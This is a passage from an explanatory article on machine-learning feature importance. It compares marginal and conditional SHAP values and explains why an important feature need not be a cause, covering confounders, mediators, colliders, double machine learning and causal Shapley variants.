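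For the third setting, the researchers took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients with a blood cancer and simulated each patient's response to a drug. The response was the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes an analysis should find. They first fitted a Lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero and tends to keep only a few features from a correlated group. If the Lasso keeps the wrong gene from a group, the right one has a marginal value of zero. Conditional values divide credit among the correlated genes, so the right gene can still rank high. At every cutoff in the ranked list, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking did.

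Chen and colleagues then replaced the Lasso with an Elastic Net, a similar regression with an additional penalty that spreads the coefficients over correlated features. Marginal values found more of the 40 genes with the Elastic Net than with the Lasso, and did about as well as the conditional values had. The conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop, while fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

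Both the learner and the explanation method can therefore spread credit among correlated features. A scientist who compares SHAP values from two studies needs to know which learner and which explanation method each study used. The gene experiment was also an easy case for finding causes, because the response was a simple sum of measured genes and no hidden factor influenced both the genes and the response.

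### Predictions for cases that do not occur

Marginal fill-in has a serious drawback when features are correlated, because combining values from different cases can produce a case unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses sex and pregnancy status. Shuffling the pregnancy column creates pregnant men, and the importance of pregnancy then depends partly on what the model predicts for them, even though it had no data from which to learn that prediction.

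Hooker and Mentch tested the effect of this extrapolation using an outcome they calculated as a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. $X_1$ to $X_5$ all had a weight of 1, and the other weights ranged from 0 to 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. When the researchers gave $X_1$ and $X_2$ a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for the linear model. For the random forest and the neural network, however, $X_1$ and $X_2$ ranked above the three other features with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

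A simpler simulation shows how this happens in a random forest. The outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_2$ has no effect of its own, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. The real cases therefore lie along a diagonal from low values of both to high values of both. Shuffling $X_2$ creates cases in the empty corners, such as a high $X_1$ with a low $X_2$. A tree predicts the outcome for such a case from the nearest cases in its partition of the data, which may come from either end of the diagonal. If they come from the low end, the prediction is far too low. The error rises, so $X_2$ looks important. Neural networks also go wrong in the empty corners, but because their predictions there vary widely from one trained network to the next.

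In these simulations, more data reduced the problem when correlations were weak, but when they were strong, some of it remained even with 5,000 cases. Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or leave-one-feature-out importance instead. Either method "requires at least one more model", as the title of a later version of the paper, written with Siyu Zhou, puts it.

SHAP values can go wrong in the same way. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression that included products of features to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. The model explained about 92% of the variance in test data. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0 (in thousands of dollars), the property tax rate had a SHAP value of 448. Some of the predictions used to calculate this value were for combinations of features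 far outside the data, and one of those predictions was −1,000. Permutation importance had the same problem. The share of land zoned for large plots had an importance of about 220 with ordinary shuffling, but 0.72 when the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values.

The size of the error depends on the model. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation affected a random forest much less than it affected the regression on the same data. A good score on test data doesn't rule out the error, because test data contain only cases that occur. Looking at the predictions that go into the explanation is a more useful check, and it is how the researchers found the house with a predicted price of minus a million dollars.

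Restricting the shuffling also changes what the importance measures. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten features and calculated the correct results for a perfect model. With independent features, $X_1$ has an importance of about 0.17. With a correlation of 0.9 and plausible replacement values, this falls to about 0.03, slightly less than the importance of a feature with half the weight, because $X_2$ already provides most of the information in $X_1$. Ordinary shuffling of a perfect model would still give 0.17, so only the excess over 0.17 is an extrapolation error. The higher value measures how much the formula depends on $X_1$, while the lower one measures how much $X_1$ adds to the other features.

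In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of bike rental data, temperature ranked high by the random forest's permutation importance but low when they shuffled the temperature column and retrained the model. The drop may be partly because retraining corrects for extrapolation and partly because the other features reveal much about temperature.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, hold that a feature must get zero credit if changing it never changes the model's prediction, a requirement they call Dummy. Conditional SHAP values violate Dummy on real data as well as in constructed examples. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, a Lasso model used only three of ten features, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. The researchers worry that in a fairness review, a conditional explanation could make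 a model appear to use a forbidden feature that the company had kept out of it.

Shapley's original theory contains a similar rule, and conditional SHAP values satisfy it. But that rule applies to the function $v$, which assigns an average prediction to each set of known features. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, knowing $X_2$ changes $v$, even though $X_2$ has no effect on $f$. The mathematical proof that Shapley values are the only fair division therefore doesn't determine which fill-in to use.

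Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal values with a causal argument. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers entered into the computer. Changing the number for one feature doesn't change the other entries, so the effect on the output is exactly what marginal fill-in calculates. Because the argument concerns only the entries, it requires no knowledge of how the real features influence each other, and it supports causal claims only about the program. For example, someone can change the body mass index in a spreadsheet without changing the waist measurement, but losing weight changes both.

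By contrast, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue that zero credit can be misleading. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Its marginal value for sex was zero, but its conditional value was similar to the original's. The new network was evidently using features correlated with sex instead, so a company could retrain a biased model in this way to make it look neutral.

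The two fairness examples use different meanings of "depends on sex". Marginal values are the better guide to whether the formula uses the sex column. Conditional values can reveal that the decisions carry information about sex, but they can't show whether that is objectionable. If $X_2$ were sex and $X_1$ a legitimate qualification, sex would still have a conditional value of 0.4 under the model $f(x)=x_1$. Chen, Janizek and colleagues also point out that an analyst can use ordinary correlations to find stand-ins for a sensitive feature.

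Frye and colleagues' best evidence against marginal values comes from a test with a known answer. They generated cases with 20 features that normally all agree, apart from some noise. In 1% of the cases, five particular features disagreed with the rest, and a detector learned to identify these outliers with perfect accuracy. A good explanation of an outlier should give those five features the highest values. Marginal SHAP values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when noise was very low, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal fill-in mixes values from different cases, which breaks the agreement between features and creates new outliers during the calculation.

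Rozenfeld replies to such examples that extrapolation is a practical problem, caused by sparse data or a badly behaved model, and that analysts can often reduce it. He considers conditional values wrong in principle because they treat correlation as causation. This objection is sound against anyone who reads a conditional value as an effect, but not against Frye and colleagues, who read it as the information a feature provides.

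A third group doubts that either version is a good measure of importance. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) conclude that such explanations generally fail to serve their purpose, except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear. Chen, Covert and colleagues answer that other methods share this difficulty. Correlated features also make the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression ambiguous, and every method has to divide the credit somehow. They recommend marginal values for understanding a model's formula and conditional values for understanding which information its predictions depend on. Researchers still differ on which values to use. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), for example, mainly uses conditional values.

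### The difficulty of computing conditional values

Even an analyst who prefers conditional values may not be able to get reliable ones. Marginal fill-in requires only a sample of cases to borrow values from, although the results vary somewhat with the sample. Conditional fill-in requires knowing which values are plausible for every possible set of known features. Using only cases that match the known values exactly may not work when the measurements are detailed, because the only match may be the case itself.

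The four telephone customers illustrate this problem. Each made a different number of complaints, so only D matches D's four complaints. Knowing the number of complaints therefore determines the prediction, and D's missing discount has a conditional SHAP value of only 0.05, compared with a marginal value of 0.15. If every value in every column is unique, all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data produces this result. Analysts can accept near matches instead, but they then have to decide how close a match must be, and that choice affects the SHAP values.

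Other methods assume that the features follow a normal distribution, or train another model to estimate the missing values or the average predictions. Chen, Covert and colleagues consider the trained models more promising, but warn that their accuracy is hard to check because the true conditional averages are unknown outside simple simulations. A software label is also not enough to establish which kind of values a method produces. Chen, Covert and colleagues class one version of TreeSHAP, a fast method for models built from decision trees, as an approximation of conditional values, but when Frye and colleagues tested TreeSHAP on survey data about drug use, the results were closer to marginal values.

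For people who use explanations at work, the choice between conditional and marginal Shapley values may affect confidence more than accuracy. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, in 3,735 case reviews. No version reliably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Conditional values raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation, while marginal values had no clear effect. The study used fast approximations, which were less accurate for conditional values than for marginal ones, so it is weak evidence of how exact conditional values would perform.

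### Association, but not causes

Conditional values have one real advantage for someone who wants to learn about the world. Frye and colleagues show that if a model predicts the true probability of an outcome $y$ for every case, the conditional average prediction becomes

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=P(Y=y\mid X_S=x_S)$$

Since the right-hand side does not contain the model, the SHAP values now describe how informative each feature is about the real outcome, averaged over the sets of other features that might already be known. A suppressor still gets credit because it is informative once another feature is known.

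Frye and colleagues checked this on the survey of drug use. They trained a random forest to predict whether people had taken LSD from which of ten other drugs they had taken. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 possible sets of those drugs and measured how much accuracy each drug added. The results agreed with the conditional values of the single forest but not with its marginal values. The conditional values showed which drugs best predict LSD use, though not whether taking one of them leads people to try LSD.

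The result depends on a good model. Conditional fill-in would not have helped with Molnar and colleagues' overfitted model, because its features were independent of each other, so the conditional and marginal values would have been the same.

Even a perfect model and exact conditional values cannot identify causes. Suppose the real outcome always equals $X_1$, so that the model $f(x)=x_1$ is perfect, and the two features again have a correlation of 0.8. If they are correlated because $X_2$ influences $X_1$, raising $X_2$ by one unit would raise the outcome by 0.8 on average. If they are correlated because $X_1$ influences $X_2$, or because something else influences both, raising $X_2$ would not change the outcome. All three processes can produce the same data, and in each of them the conditional value of $X_2$ for the case $(1,1)$ is 0.4, which equals neither effect.

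Rozenfeld explains that the conditional SHAP value of 0.4 is the average of two results. If the calculation introduces $X_2$ first, as it would if $X_2$ influenced $X_1$, then $X_2$ gets 0.8 and $X_1$ gets 0.2. If it introduces $X_1$ first, $X_2$ gets nothing. The average therefore gives equal weight to two opposite assumptions about which feature influences the other.

Marginal values do not solve this problem, because the marginal value of $X_2$ is zero in all three processes, including the one in which $X_2$ affects the outcome through $X_1$. Some variants of SHAP choose between the processes with a diagram of which features influence which, but the analyst has to supply the diagram, and Chen, Covert and colleagues note that in the vast majority of applications nobody knows it.

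## Why an important feature need not be a cause

A model can predict well as long as the correlations it uses persist in new data, whatever the reason for them. Someone who wants to change the outcome also needs to know what would happen if they changed a feature. That depends on which things influence which. Researchers draw these influences as arrows in a causal graph, where an arrow from X to Y means that changing X can change Y while everything else in the graph stays fixed.

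### What a good model does with each structure

A confounder is a common cause of a feature and the outcome, with the arrows U → X and U → Y. Suppose that U has a standard normal distribution and that

$$X=U+e_1,\qquad Y=U+e_2$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. At the telephone company, U could be how bad a customer's service is, X how much the customer complains, and Y how strongly the customer wants to leave. If U is missing from the data, the best linear prediction of Y multiplies X by

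$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}=\frac{1}{2}$$

This coefficient correctly describes an association, because customers with an X one unit higher have a Y half a unit higher on average. But the formula for Y does not contain X, so if the company raised every customer's X by one unit, the model's predictions would rise by 0.5 and Y would stay the same.

More data does not help. The standard error of the coefficient is about 0.09 with 100 customers and about 0.001 with a million, so the estimate approaches 0.5 even though the effect is zero. Testing the model on new customers does not reveal the problem either, because X reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1.5. Measuring U and including it in the model does help, because the best prediction is then U itself and the coefficient of X falls to zero.

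The table compares this case with three other structures that have the same kind of noise. Each model is the best possible for its features.

| Structure | Formulas | Coefficient of X in the best model | Effect on Y of raising X by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause U, not measured | $X=U+e_1$, $Y=U+e_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |
| Common cause U, measured | the same | 0 | 0 |
| X is an effect of Y | $X=Y+e_1$ | 0.5 | 0 |
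| Mediator M, measured | $M=X+e_1$, $Y=M+e_2$ | 0 | 1 |
| Collider C, measured | $C=X+Y+e_1$, with X and Y unrelated | −0.5 | 0 |

**An effect of the outcome** (Y → X) often predicts the outcome very well. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) gives the example of a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. Grades are informative because studying raises them, but giving a student a few extra points would not change how long the student had studied. Medical models rely heavily on such features, since symptoms and test results are mostly consequences of a disease. In the heart disease example from Wright and colleagues, the most important feature was the number of major vessels visible on an X-ray test, which is a sign of the disease.

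**A proxy** is a feature that stands in for something unmeasured. The arrows are the same as for an unmeasured confounder, and X has a coefficient of 0.5 because it is a proxy for U. Proxies can make a model very accurate even when none of its features is a cause. If the data contain 99 features that each equal U plus their own noise, the best model gives each of them a coefficient of 0.01 and has a mean squared error of 1.01. Even a model that used U itself could only reduce the error to 1.

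A **mediator** lies on the path from a cause to the outcome (X → M → Y). Once a model has M, X adds no further information about Y, so a good model does not use X even though the whole effect starts with X. Dassen simulated this structure in *PDP and Causal Interpretation* and trained random forests at three noise levels and three sample sizes. The true effect was a one-unit rise in Y for every unit of X, but the partial dependence plots were mostly much flatter, and in four of the nine settings they sloped downwards.

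The direct effect is what remains when the mediators stay fixed, while the total effect also includes what passes through them. The two can have opposite signs. Zhao and Hastie found that Boston house prices rose with distance from the city's employment centres, but a random forest's predictions fell with distance when the other features stayed fixed. They suggest that districts near the centre have problems, such as more crime, that lower prices, and that people would pay more for the closer of two otherwise similar districts.

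An unmeasured mediator causes a different kind of confusion. In *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning*, Buijsman discusses a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. Buijsman calls the level of care a confounder, but it is a mediator, since asthma led to intensive care, which improved survival. Under the hospital's policy, having asthma may actually have lowered the risk. Sending these patients home because of their low predicted risk would be dangerous, since they would lose the care that kept it low.

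A **collider** is a common effect of two things (X → C ← Y). Even if X and Y are unrelated overall, they can be related among cases with the same C, because the more of C comes from X, the less is left for Y to explain. The best model therefore predicts Y as half of C − X. In the diabetes example, blood glucose is a collider because both breakfast and diabetes affect it. Martin and Haufe regard collider bias and the suppressor's misleading score as the same phenomenon.

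Molnar and colleagues simulated a dataset with five features, some of which were causes of the outcome and some of which were not. Every direct causal effect had a strength of 1, and all noise had a variance of 1. A linear model explained 94.3% of the variance in the outcome. Its coefficients for the five features, $x_1$ to $x_5$, were all between 0.32 and 0.35 in absolute value, and only the coefficient of $x_3$ was negative.

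Changing $x_3$, $x_4$ or $x_5$ has no effect on the outcome, but their coefficients are as large in size as those of the two causes, $x_1$ and $x_2$. These coefficients fit a graph in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the outcome, $x_1$ also causes $x_2$, the outcome causes $x_4$ and $x_5$, and $x_3$ contributes only to $x_4$. The best coefficients for that graph are all exactly one third in size, with a minus sign for $x_3$, and the model would explain 94.4% of the variance. The coefficients would be misleading for the real causes too. Raising $x_1$ by one unit would raise the outcome by 2, including 1 through $x_2$, while the coefficient of $x_1$ is only one third.

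### A simulation of customer retention

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the documentation of the SHAP software, warns against causal readings. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, including SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg, simulated 10,000 subscribers and trained an XGBoost model on eight features to predict who would renew. The model had no data on how much each customer needed the product or how many bugs the customer ran into, though both influenced renewal.

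The features with the highest average SHAP values were the discount, ad spend and the number of bugs reported. None of them has the effect that its SHAP values suggest.

| Feature | True effect on renewal | Pattern in the SHAP values | Reason for the difference | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | slightly positive | negative | unmeasured product need | an experiment |
| Ad spend | none | positive | monthly usage and last upgrade, both measured | double machine learning |
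| Bugs reported | none | positive | unmeasured product need and bugs | an experiment |
| Sales calls | positive | positive but too small | other interactions act as a mediator | removing interactions from the model |
| Economy | positive | about right | none | nothing |

In the simulation, product need influences renewal by far the most. One additional unit of need raises the log-odds of renewal (the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing) by 1.26, whereas the largest possible discount raises them by 0.175. Customers who need the product less get larger discounts and renew less often, so discounts appear to reduce renewal. Customers who need it more use it more, run into more bugs and report a larger share of them, so reporting bugs appears to increase renewal.

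Ad spend has a weight of zero in the formula for renewal. The simulated company spends more on customers who use the product a lot or have upgraded recently, and these customers renew more often for reasons other than the ads. XGBoost favours simple models, and using one feature that summarises two causes helps to keep a model simple.

Since the data include both of those causes, Dillon and colleagues could correct this error with double machine learning, a method that removes the influence of measured confounders. It assumes that

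$$Y=\theta T+g(X)+E_1,\qquad T=m(X)+E_2$$

where $T$ is the feature someone might change, $X$ stands for the measured confounders, $E_1$ and $E_2$ are noise, and $\theta$ is the effect of $T$ on the outcome. The analyst trains one model to predict $T$ from the confounders and another to predict $Y$ from them. The analyst then subtracts both predictions and regresses what is left of $Y$ on what is left of $T$. In the confounder example with U measured, only the unrelated noise terms $e_2$ and $e_1$ would be left, so the estimated effect would correctly be about zero.

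The method correctly found no evidence that ad spend has an effect (P = 0.85), although the test was probably not sensitive. In the simulation's code, ad spend can vary by at most 0.09 once usage and the last upgrade are known, and the estimate depends on that small remaining variation.

Double machine learning failed for the discount. It estimated a large negative effect even with all seven other features as controls, because none of them measures product need well enough. Bug reports have the same problem. Dillon and colleagues conclude that only some source of randomness can separate the effect of a discount from that of product need. A company can offer discounts at random, or it can sometimes use partial randomness, for example by sending a random group an email that encourages them to try a feature, or by comparing customers just above and just below the cutoff for an offer.

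Sales calls need the opposite treatment from ad spend. A sales call leads to further interactions with the customer and increases the customer's perceived need for the product, and both raise the chance of renewal. By the simulation's formula, only about an eighth of a call's total effect is direct. Controlling for interactions hides part of the indirect effect. A model trained on sales calls alone had SHAP values that matched the true effect better. Leaving out the other features worked because the simulation assigns sales calls at random, so they have no confounders.

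Dillon and colleagues advise analysts to control for a feature if they are unsure about it, because an unnecessary control tends to hide or split effects, while a missing one tends to create false effects. This advice is reasonable if the feature is either a confounder or a mediator, but bad if it may be a collider, since controlling for a collider can also create a false effect. Zhao and Hastie describe a feature that is both a confounder and a collider. The estimate is biased whether the analyst leaves that feature out or controls for it alone.

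### When a causal reading is justified

The economy's estimated effect on renewal was correct in the simulation because the economy varied independently of every other influence on renewal, measured or not. Features like this are rare outside experiments. Zhao and Hastie explain conditions under which a partial dependence plot can justify a causal reading without such independence.

They noticed that the formula for a partial dependence plot looks the same as one that Judea Pearl published in 1993 for calculating a causal effect from observational data. For a feature $X_j$, the two formulas are

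$$\mathrm{PD}(x)=\mathbb E_{X_{-j}}\bigl[f(x,X_{-j})\bigr]$$

$$\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_j=x)]=\mathbb E_{X_{-j}}\bigl[\mathbb E(Y\mid X_j=x,X_{-j})\bigr]$$

The plot therefore shows the average causal effect if two conditions hold. First, the model $f$ must give the true average outcome for every combination of features that enters the formula. Second, the other features must form a valid adjustment set, meaning that controlling for them removes all confounding without removing any of the effect. Pearl's back-door criterion is one way to check the second condition on a causal graph. It requires that none of the other features be a direct or indirect effect of $X_j$, and that together they block every path between $X_j$ and $Y$ that begins with an arrow into $X_j$. Controlling for a confounder blocks a path through it, but a path through a collider is already blocked, and controlling for the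 collider opens that path.

Dassen's simulations support this. When the model included a confounder of X and the outcome, the partial dependence plots were close to the true effect of changing X, except at the extremes, where data were scarce. When it included a mediator through which X had half its effect, the plots were too flat, and a larger sample did not correct them.

Zhao and Hastie applied the conditions to air pollution and house prices in Boston. They assumed that nitrogen oxides do not influence any of the other features, such as crime or the age of the houses, and that those features block all back-door paths. Under these assumptions, plots from three models suggest that pollution hardly affects prices until it reaches a concentration of about 0.67 (in the dataset's units), where prices drop. The researchers leave open whether the drop is causal or due to remaining confounding.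 They add that such plots can suggest a causal hypothesis but should not replace a randomised experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

The same set of features can be valid for estimating one feature's total effect but not another's. In data on the fuel consumption of cars, Zhao and Hastie treat acceleration as an effect of all the other features, such as weight and horsepower, so its partial dependence plot can show its total effect. Country of origin comes before all the others in the causal order, because manufacturers in different countries build engines of different sizes. Its plot from the same model leaves out the part of its effect that passes through engine size. Comparing the heights of the two plots therefore means comparing a total effect with a direct one.

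Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, state conditions for a weaker conclusion, that a feature has some direct effect. They consider the average change in a model's prediction when a yes-or-no feature switches from no to yes and the other features keep their values. They prove that this change is non-zero exactly for the direct causes of the outcome, provided that

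- the data include every relevant variable
- no feature is an effect of the outcome
- the model gives the exact probability of the outcome for every case
- the data contain no independence between variables that the causal graph does not imply.

The last condition, faithfulness, rules out coincidental cancellations such as the one in the XOR example, where each coin is a direct cause but has an average effect of zero.

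This result is appealing because it requires little causal knowledge. The analyst has to know that each feature comes before the outcome, but not how the features influence each other. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, biologists know that gene activity leads to protein production, but many of the influences among the genes are unknown.

It is much harder to be sure that nothing relevant is missing. Cheng and colleagues extend their theorem to some cases with unmeasured causes, but they count a proxy for an unmeasured cause as a correct finding. By that standard, X in the confounder example is a correct finding, even though changing it has no effect. This standard may suit a biologist looking for leads, but it would mislead a company deciding what to spend money on.

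### Extracting causal structure from predictive models

Buijsman argues cautiously that scientists can get causal explanations from ordinary predictive models. Researchers can condense a neural network into a few equations with meaningful variables. They propose a set of equations, change a variable in it, and check whether the corresponding change inside the network has the same result. When a language model with seven billion parameters had to judge whether a price lay within a given range, equations with at most two intermediate variables matched its behaviour in 85% of test cases. Condensing a climate network in this way might produce equations that relate temperature to carbon dioxide and sea ice, which researchers could test as a hypothesis about the climate.

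Buijsman also raises the main objection, that the equations describe dependencies inside the network, not necessarily in the world. The pneumonia model would yield an arrow from asthma to a lower risk of death, and a climate network whose predictions violate the conservation of energy would yield equations that violate it too. Adding more variables can reduce confounding, but a predictive model still does not account for how its inputs influence one another. The extracted equations therefore seem to be at most a starting point for experiments, which is how Buijsman treats them.

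Other methods try to infer causal arrows directly from the data, some with machine learning models built for the purpose. One approach tests which variables are independent. If A and C are unrelated overall but related among cases with the same B, B is probably a collider, with arrows pointing to it from A and C. Often, however, several graphs imply the same independences, so the tests cannot distinguish them. With only two correlated variables, for example, these tests cannot determine which one influences the other.

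Some methods avoid this gap by always returning a complete graph, but they make errors. Buijsman reports a test of one that uses neural networks to compare possible graphs. In 100 runs on the same dataset, it found one true arrow 54 times and reversed it 35 times. It also included one false arrow in 95 of the runs, so agreement between runs did not guarantee that an arrow existed.

### Shapley values that use causal knowledge

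An expert may know some of the causal arrows even if the data cannot reveal them, and several variants of Shapley values use this knowledge. They are easiest to compare on the earlier example of a perfect model, $f(x)=x_1$, whose two features have a correlation of 0.8. For the case $(1,1)$, the model predicts 1. The table shows how much of that prediction each variant credits to $X_2$, which the model never uses, under three possible reasons for the correlation.

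| Variant | Causal knowledge required | $X_2$ influences $X_1$ | $X_1$ influences $X_2$ | Hidden common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | none | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asymmetric | a full or partial causal order of the features | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Causal | the same order, and whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations among features without an order | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
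| do-Shapley | the full causal graph, including the outcome | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| *True effect of raising $X_2$ by 1* | | *0.8* | *0* | *0* |

Asymmetric Shapley values keep conditional fill-in but count only orders in which causes come before their effects. If $X_2$ influences $X_1$, the calculation always introduces $X_2$ first, so $X_2$ gets all the credit for its indirect influence. Because fewer orders count, exact calculation is sometimes faster than for ordinary SHAP values. Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove this for certain kinds of problem in *Beyond Shapley*. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) proposes asymmetric Shapley values as a measure of gene importance.

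*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses of asymmetric values. If two features have a hidden common cause, neither comes first in the causal order, and the method falls back on ordinary conditional values. It therefore gives $X_2$ credit for an influence that does not exist. The values also depend on the order even when the features have no influence on each other. For a network that has learned XOR, each coin normally gets a value of 1/4 when the prediction is 1. If an analyst declares that one coin comes before the other, the first coin's value becomes 0 and the second's becomes 1/2.

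The causal Shapley values that Heskes and colleagues propose replace conditional fill-in with the values that the absent features would take if someone set the known ones:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

Setting $X_2$ changes $X_1$ only if $X_2$ influences it, so the method can distinguish a cause from a mere correlate. A partial causal order is enough. The analyst sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and states whether the correlations within each group come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence. *shapr* (2025) presents a package for R and Python in which users specify this information.

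Heskes and colleagues tested the method on bike rentals in Washington, with the season as a possible cause of the weather. They compared a day in October and a day in December 2012, both about 13 degrees and both with a little over 6,000 predicted rentals. Marginal values were nearly the same for the two days and gave almost all the credit to temperature. Causal values gave credit to both season and temperature, and distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Heskes and colleagues think that whether causal or asymmetric values are better may depend on the context, since people sometimes give credit mainly to the earliest cause in a chain.

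A causal Shapley value is still a share of credit, not the size of an effect. If $X_2$ influences $X_1$, raising $X_2$ by one unit raises the outcome by 0.8, but the causal value of $X_2$ is 0.4 because the method splits the credit for the indirect effect between the two features.

Causal SHAP still explains the model, so it can credit a feature that does not cause the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an example with the chain X → M → Y, where a model predicts M from X and Y. For a prediction 0.5 above average, Causal SHAP credits 0.375 to X and 0.125 to Y, although Y is an effect of M. Y receives credit because the model uses it and the analyst has described only how the features influence each other, not how they relate to the outcome.

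The do-Shapley value replaces the model's prediction with the real outcome, so that $v(S)=\mathbb E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) prove that any feature that is not a direct or indirect cause of the outcome then gets exactly zero. In the chain, Y would get nothing and X the full 0.5. Parafita and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Marginal values ignore that education leads to seniority, while conditional values account for it but also treat a degree as if it changed a person's age.

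This variant needs the most knowledge. The analyst has to supply the full graph, and the available data must be enough to calculate the effect of setting any combination of features. With *K* features there are up to $2^K$ such effects, and earlier versions of the method needed a separate formula for each. Parafita and colleagues instead train one model of the whole process, in which they can set any feature and observe the simulated outcome.

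Martin and Haufe designed their own variant, cc-Shapley, to remove collider bias. It also requires the full graph and no hidden common causes. It treats the feature being scored as observed and the other features as set by intervention. Setting a patient's glucose level by intervention would break its connection with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast correctly gets no importance for diabetes. The glucose reading keeps its importance because observing it is informative about diabetes. An effect of the outcome can therefore still have a high cc-Shapley value.

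All of these variants rely on the analyst's causal knowledge being correct. If Dillon and colleagues had computed do-Shapley values from a causal graph that omitted product need, the values would have counted the confounded association between discounts and renewals as an effect, just as double machine learning did.

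## How an explanation can become an estimate of something real

Explanation methods rarely show what causes an outcome, but sometimes an analyst only wants to know about an association. A teacher might ask, for example, how students' language grades are related to their mathematics grades. Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022) argue in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that an explanation of a model can be a proper estimate of such an association. The analyst must first decide what to estimate, then choose an explanation method that would give the right answer if the model were perfect.

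### Auditing a model and learning about the world

Freiesleben and colleagues think much of the confusion about explanation methods comes from mixing up two goals. One is to audit the model itself, perhaps to find a bug or check that it meets legal requirements. The other is scientific inference, which uses the model to learn about the process that produced the data. An auditor may reasonably ask what the model predicts for a pregnant man, because a user could enter that combination by mistake. The answer is of no use to a scientist, because it corresponds to nothing in the world.

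In an earlier version of the paper, Freiesleben and colleagues add that the two goals require opposite attitudes. The auditor is sceptical of the model and checks it against facts or standards they already have. The scientist hopes to learn something new and so has to trust the model, which is reasonable only after a careful audit. The two attitudes can be hard to keep separate in practice. An analyst who rejects every surprising result as a fault in the model and accepts every expected one as a finding will learn nothing from the model.

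Scientists have traditionally learned from models whose parts each stand for something. In Newton's model of the Earth and the Moon, one number is the mass of the Earth and another is the mass of the Moon. In a simple linear regression, the coefficient directly describes the association between two variables. Freiesleben and colleagues fitted such a regression to data on Portuguese school students, whose grades run from 0 to 20. The coefficient was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91), meaning that the expected mathematics grade rises by 0.77 points for each additional point in Portuguese.

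They then trained a three-layer neural network on all the features, including study time, absences and the parents' education. Its mean squared error on test data was 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the simple regression, so its predictions were typically off by about 3 points rather than 4. But none of the network's weights represents anything about the students. The same weight can raise or lower a prediction, depending on all the others. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that such a model represents the world only as a whole, so a scientist should study the function it computes rather than its parts.

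### What a perfect model would represent

What the whole model can represent depends on the loss function used in training. Take all students who share the same feature values $x$, and suppose that a model predicts the grade $c$ for each of them. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb E\bigl[(Y-c)^2\mid X=x\bigr]=\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X=x)+\bigl(\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]-c\bigr)^2$$

The first term on the right does not depend on the prediction, and the second is zero when $c$ is the average grade of these students. The ideal model under squared error is therefore the conditional mean, $m(x)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X=x]$.

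The ideal prediction depends on the loss. If three students with identical features have grades of 8, 10 and 15, the ideal prediction is their mean, 11, under squared error and their median, 10, under absolute error. In classification, a model that minimises cross-entropy approximates the probability of each class, while a model that only minimises the number of wrong answers approximates the most probable class. A doctor could not use the second kind of model to learn whether a risk rises from 60% to 90%, because its ideal prediction is the same in both cases.

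### From a question to a curve

Freiesleben and colleagues' procedure begins with a scientific question, which the analyst turns into an estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. In their example, an educator wants to know how language skills are related to mathematical skills. With grades as measures of skill, the estimand is the average mathematics grade $Y$ among students with a particular Portuguese grade $X_p$:

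$$Q(x_p)=\mathbb E[Y\mid X_p=x_p]$$

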